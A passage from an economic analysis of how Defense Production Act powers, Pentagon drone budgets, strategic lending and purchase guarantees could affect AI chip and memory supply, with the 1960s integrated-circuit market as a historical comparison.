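Governments have threatened or considered stronger uses of the Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that defence officials warned Anthropic in February 2026 that they might invoke it to get wider use of the company's models. That dispute concerned software and the limits on its use, not hardware. In November the *Washington Post* reported that officials had discussed using the Act against Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*,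 the idea was to press the board to reinstate him, and one source said the government could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. HuffPost Greece's summary of the *Washington Post* report notes that an unnamed Pentagon official denied that any such discussions took place, so the report is weak evidence even of an intention to use the Act.

Besides ratings, the Act allows allocation orders, which let the government control how a whole market distributes a scarce product. Such an order could in principle reserve a share of Nvidia's output. From 2018 to 2024 the government used this power only once, in April 2020, when the president issued an order for medical supplies such as face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

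A rating changes who gets the chips but does not change s in the formula. At 1,000 racks a week, filling the central case over a year would take 31 racks a week, so other customers would wait about 3% longer. A rating can bind Nvidia, but the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make the processors and much of the memory are outside US jurisdiction, so American officials can change the order of Nvidia's deliveries far more easily than they can increase them.

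### Chips in drones and vehicles

The Pentagon's drone programme would put computers into far more machines than its data-centre plan, but each computer would be small. If the department spent the whole $16.9 billion for unmanned craft on drones costing $5,000 each, it would get about 3.4 million. If each carried a chip with 1% of an H100's speed, as in the earlier example, together they would match the computing power of 34,000 H100s, or 3% of the central case for data centres. The real number would be much lower, because the same money also has to buy unmanned ships, submarines and ground vehicles.

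Larger machines can carry faster computers, but there are fewer large machines. If the armed forces fitted 10,000 vehicles and vessels with computers half as fast as an H100, that would add demand for only 5,000 H100-equivalents.

The chips in drones often come from different factories than data-centre GPUs. Samsung makes the processor in Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones, on an older process than TSMC uses for data-centre GPUs. The Orin also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so a surge in drone orders would take little capacity from the scarcest parts of the AI supply chain.

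Ordinary low-power memory is an exception because drone computers and AI servers both use it. Counting drones by computing power alone misses this competition for memory. Each Vera Rubin rack contains 54 terabytes of it, about three times as much as a GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein warns that a shortage could hold back later expansion. If 3.4 million drones each carried 8 gigabytes, they would use about as much memory as 500 Vera Rubin racks, almost a third of the central case.

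### Loans, guaranteed purchases and factories

Defence money can affect the market through loans, without buying GPUs. The request includes $20 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that the Pentagon considers important for national security. The $20 billion is a credit subsidy, which is money set aside to cover the loans' expected cost to the government, for instance from defaults. The Department of War wants to use it with $200 billion of lending authority that Congress granted in 2025. If the office lent the full amount, each dollar of subsidy would support ten dollars of loans.

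Chip factories would have to compete with mines, shipyards and many other borrowers for those loans. If they got a tenth of the money, or $20 billion, it would pay for about one and a half memory plants like the $13 billion one SK Hynix plans to open in 2030. Factories funded this way would take years to produce chips, but they could add more output than the Pentagon's own orders.

The formula changes when the government pays for supply. Suppose a subsidy lets factories offer X more chips at the current price. The price then falls, buyers take more, and some other producers cut back, which gives:

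added output = X × d/(s + d)

With the short-run values above, five-sixths of any capacity the government could open quickly would add to the total. With the long-run values, only a third would, because manufacturers would have built much of it anyway. Support for factories therefore adds most where manufacturers cannot expand on their own, as with a new source of packaging or memory, and little where they are already expanding quickly.

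A government can insure a factory by promising to buy its output if nobody else does, which lets the owner borrow and build sooner. If private demand holds up, the government may never have to buy anything. In AI chips, Nvidia already gives suppliers this kind of assurance on a much larger scale. It expects to fulfil $203 billion of its $390 billion in supply commitments in the financial year that ends in January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon's $23.6 billion request for support under the Defense Production Act is about a ninth of that $203 billion, and only part of the money would go to chips.

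The Act's record in electronics is also modest. The Pentagon used it to invest $388 million in the field from 2018 to 2024, or about $55 million a year, by GAO's count. Most such investments first require the president to find that they are needed to prevent a shortfall, a step that takes 6 to 12 months. President Trump invoked the Act again in June 2026, but for weapons. *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (Jones, Stone and Chiacu) lists rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems as the bottlenecks. Civilian policy has done much more for chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for them, and the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion of CHIPS Act money for secure military production.

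The Defense Production Act may affect demand for chips more through power equipment. In April 2026 the administration made the formal findings that allow it to finance grid equipment, gas infrastructure and other energy projects under the Act, according to FAS's *Trump's DPA Play*. More transformers would help data centres of every kind connect to the grid sooner, so private buyers could use more chips. But the administration also gave the Energy Department authority to decide whose energy contracts come first, so a data centre could lose its place to a project that officials consider more urgent.

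### The precedent of the integrated circuit

Military buying has transformed a chip market before. Engineers built the first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, in 1958 and 1959. The early customers were the guidance computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile. Figures that the economist John Tilton published in 1971 show how quickly the market then grew:

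| Year | US output | Average price per circuit | Share bought for defence and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

Government purchases kept growing, from $4 million to about $115 million, but private purchases grew faster once circuits were cheap enough to use in ordinary computers.

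Those early orders had a large effect because of two conditions that don't hold for AI chips. At $50 a circuit there were almost no private buyers to displace, so d in the formula was close to zero and nearly every order added to output. Missile and spacecraft designers would pay that price because weight and reliability mattered so much to them. In 2026, private companies want more AI chips than factories can make.

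The second condition was that manufacturers were still learning to make the product. By 1965 they had made about 150 times as many circuits as in 1962 alone, which is a little over seven doublings, and the price had fallen to a sixth. The price therefore fell about 22% for each doubling of total output. Learning explains only part of this fall, because better designs and competition also lowered the price.

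If AI chips followed the same curve, the 52,000 extra GPUs in the long-run case would cut costs by about half a percent. Nvidia's claim of 1,000 racks a week implies about 3.7 million GPUs a year, so the extra GPUs would add 1.4% to a single year's output. Costs would fall by less if the calculation included all the GPUs that Nvidia had made before.

The precedent fits better where the military is still almost the only customer. Bloomberg's *Trump Issues Order to Spur Production of Rare-Earth Magnets* (2019) mentions that the government had used the Defense Production Act to get companies equipment to make radiation-hardened chips, a market so small that the companies might not have invested on their own. Secure packaging and data centres in armoured containers could be similar. Defence orders can create those products, but the products use few of the chips that train and run large AI models.
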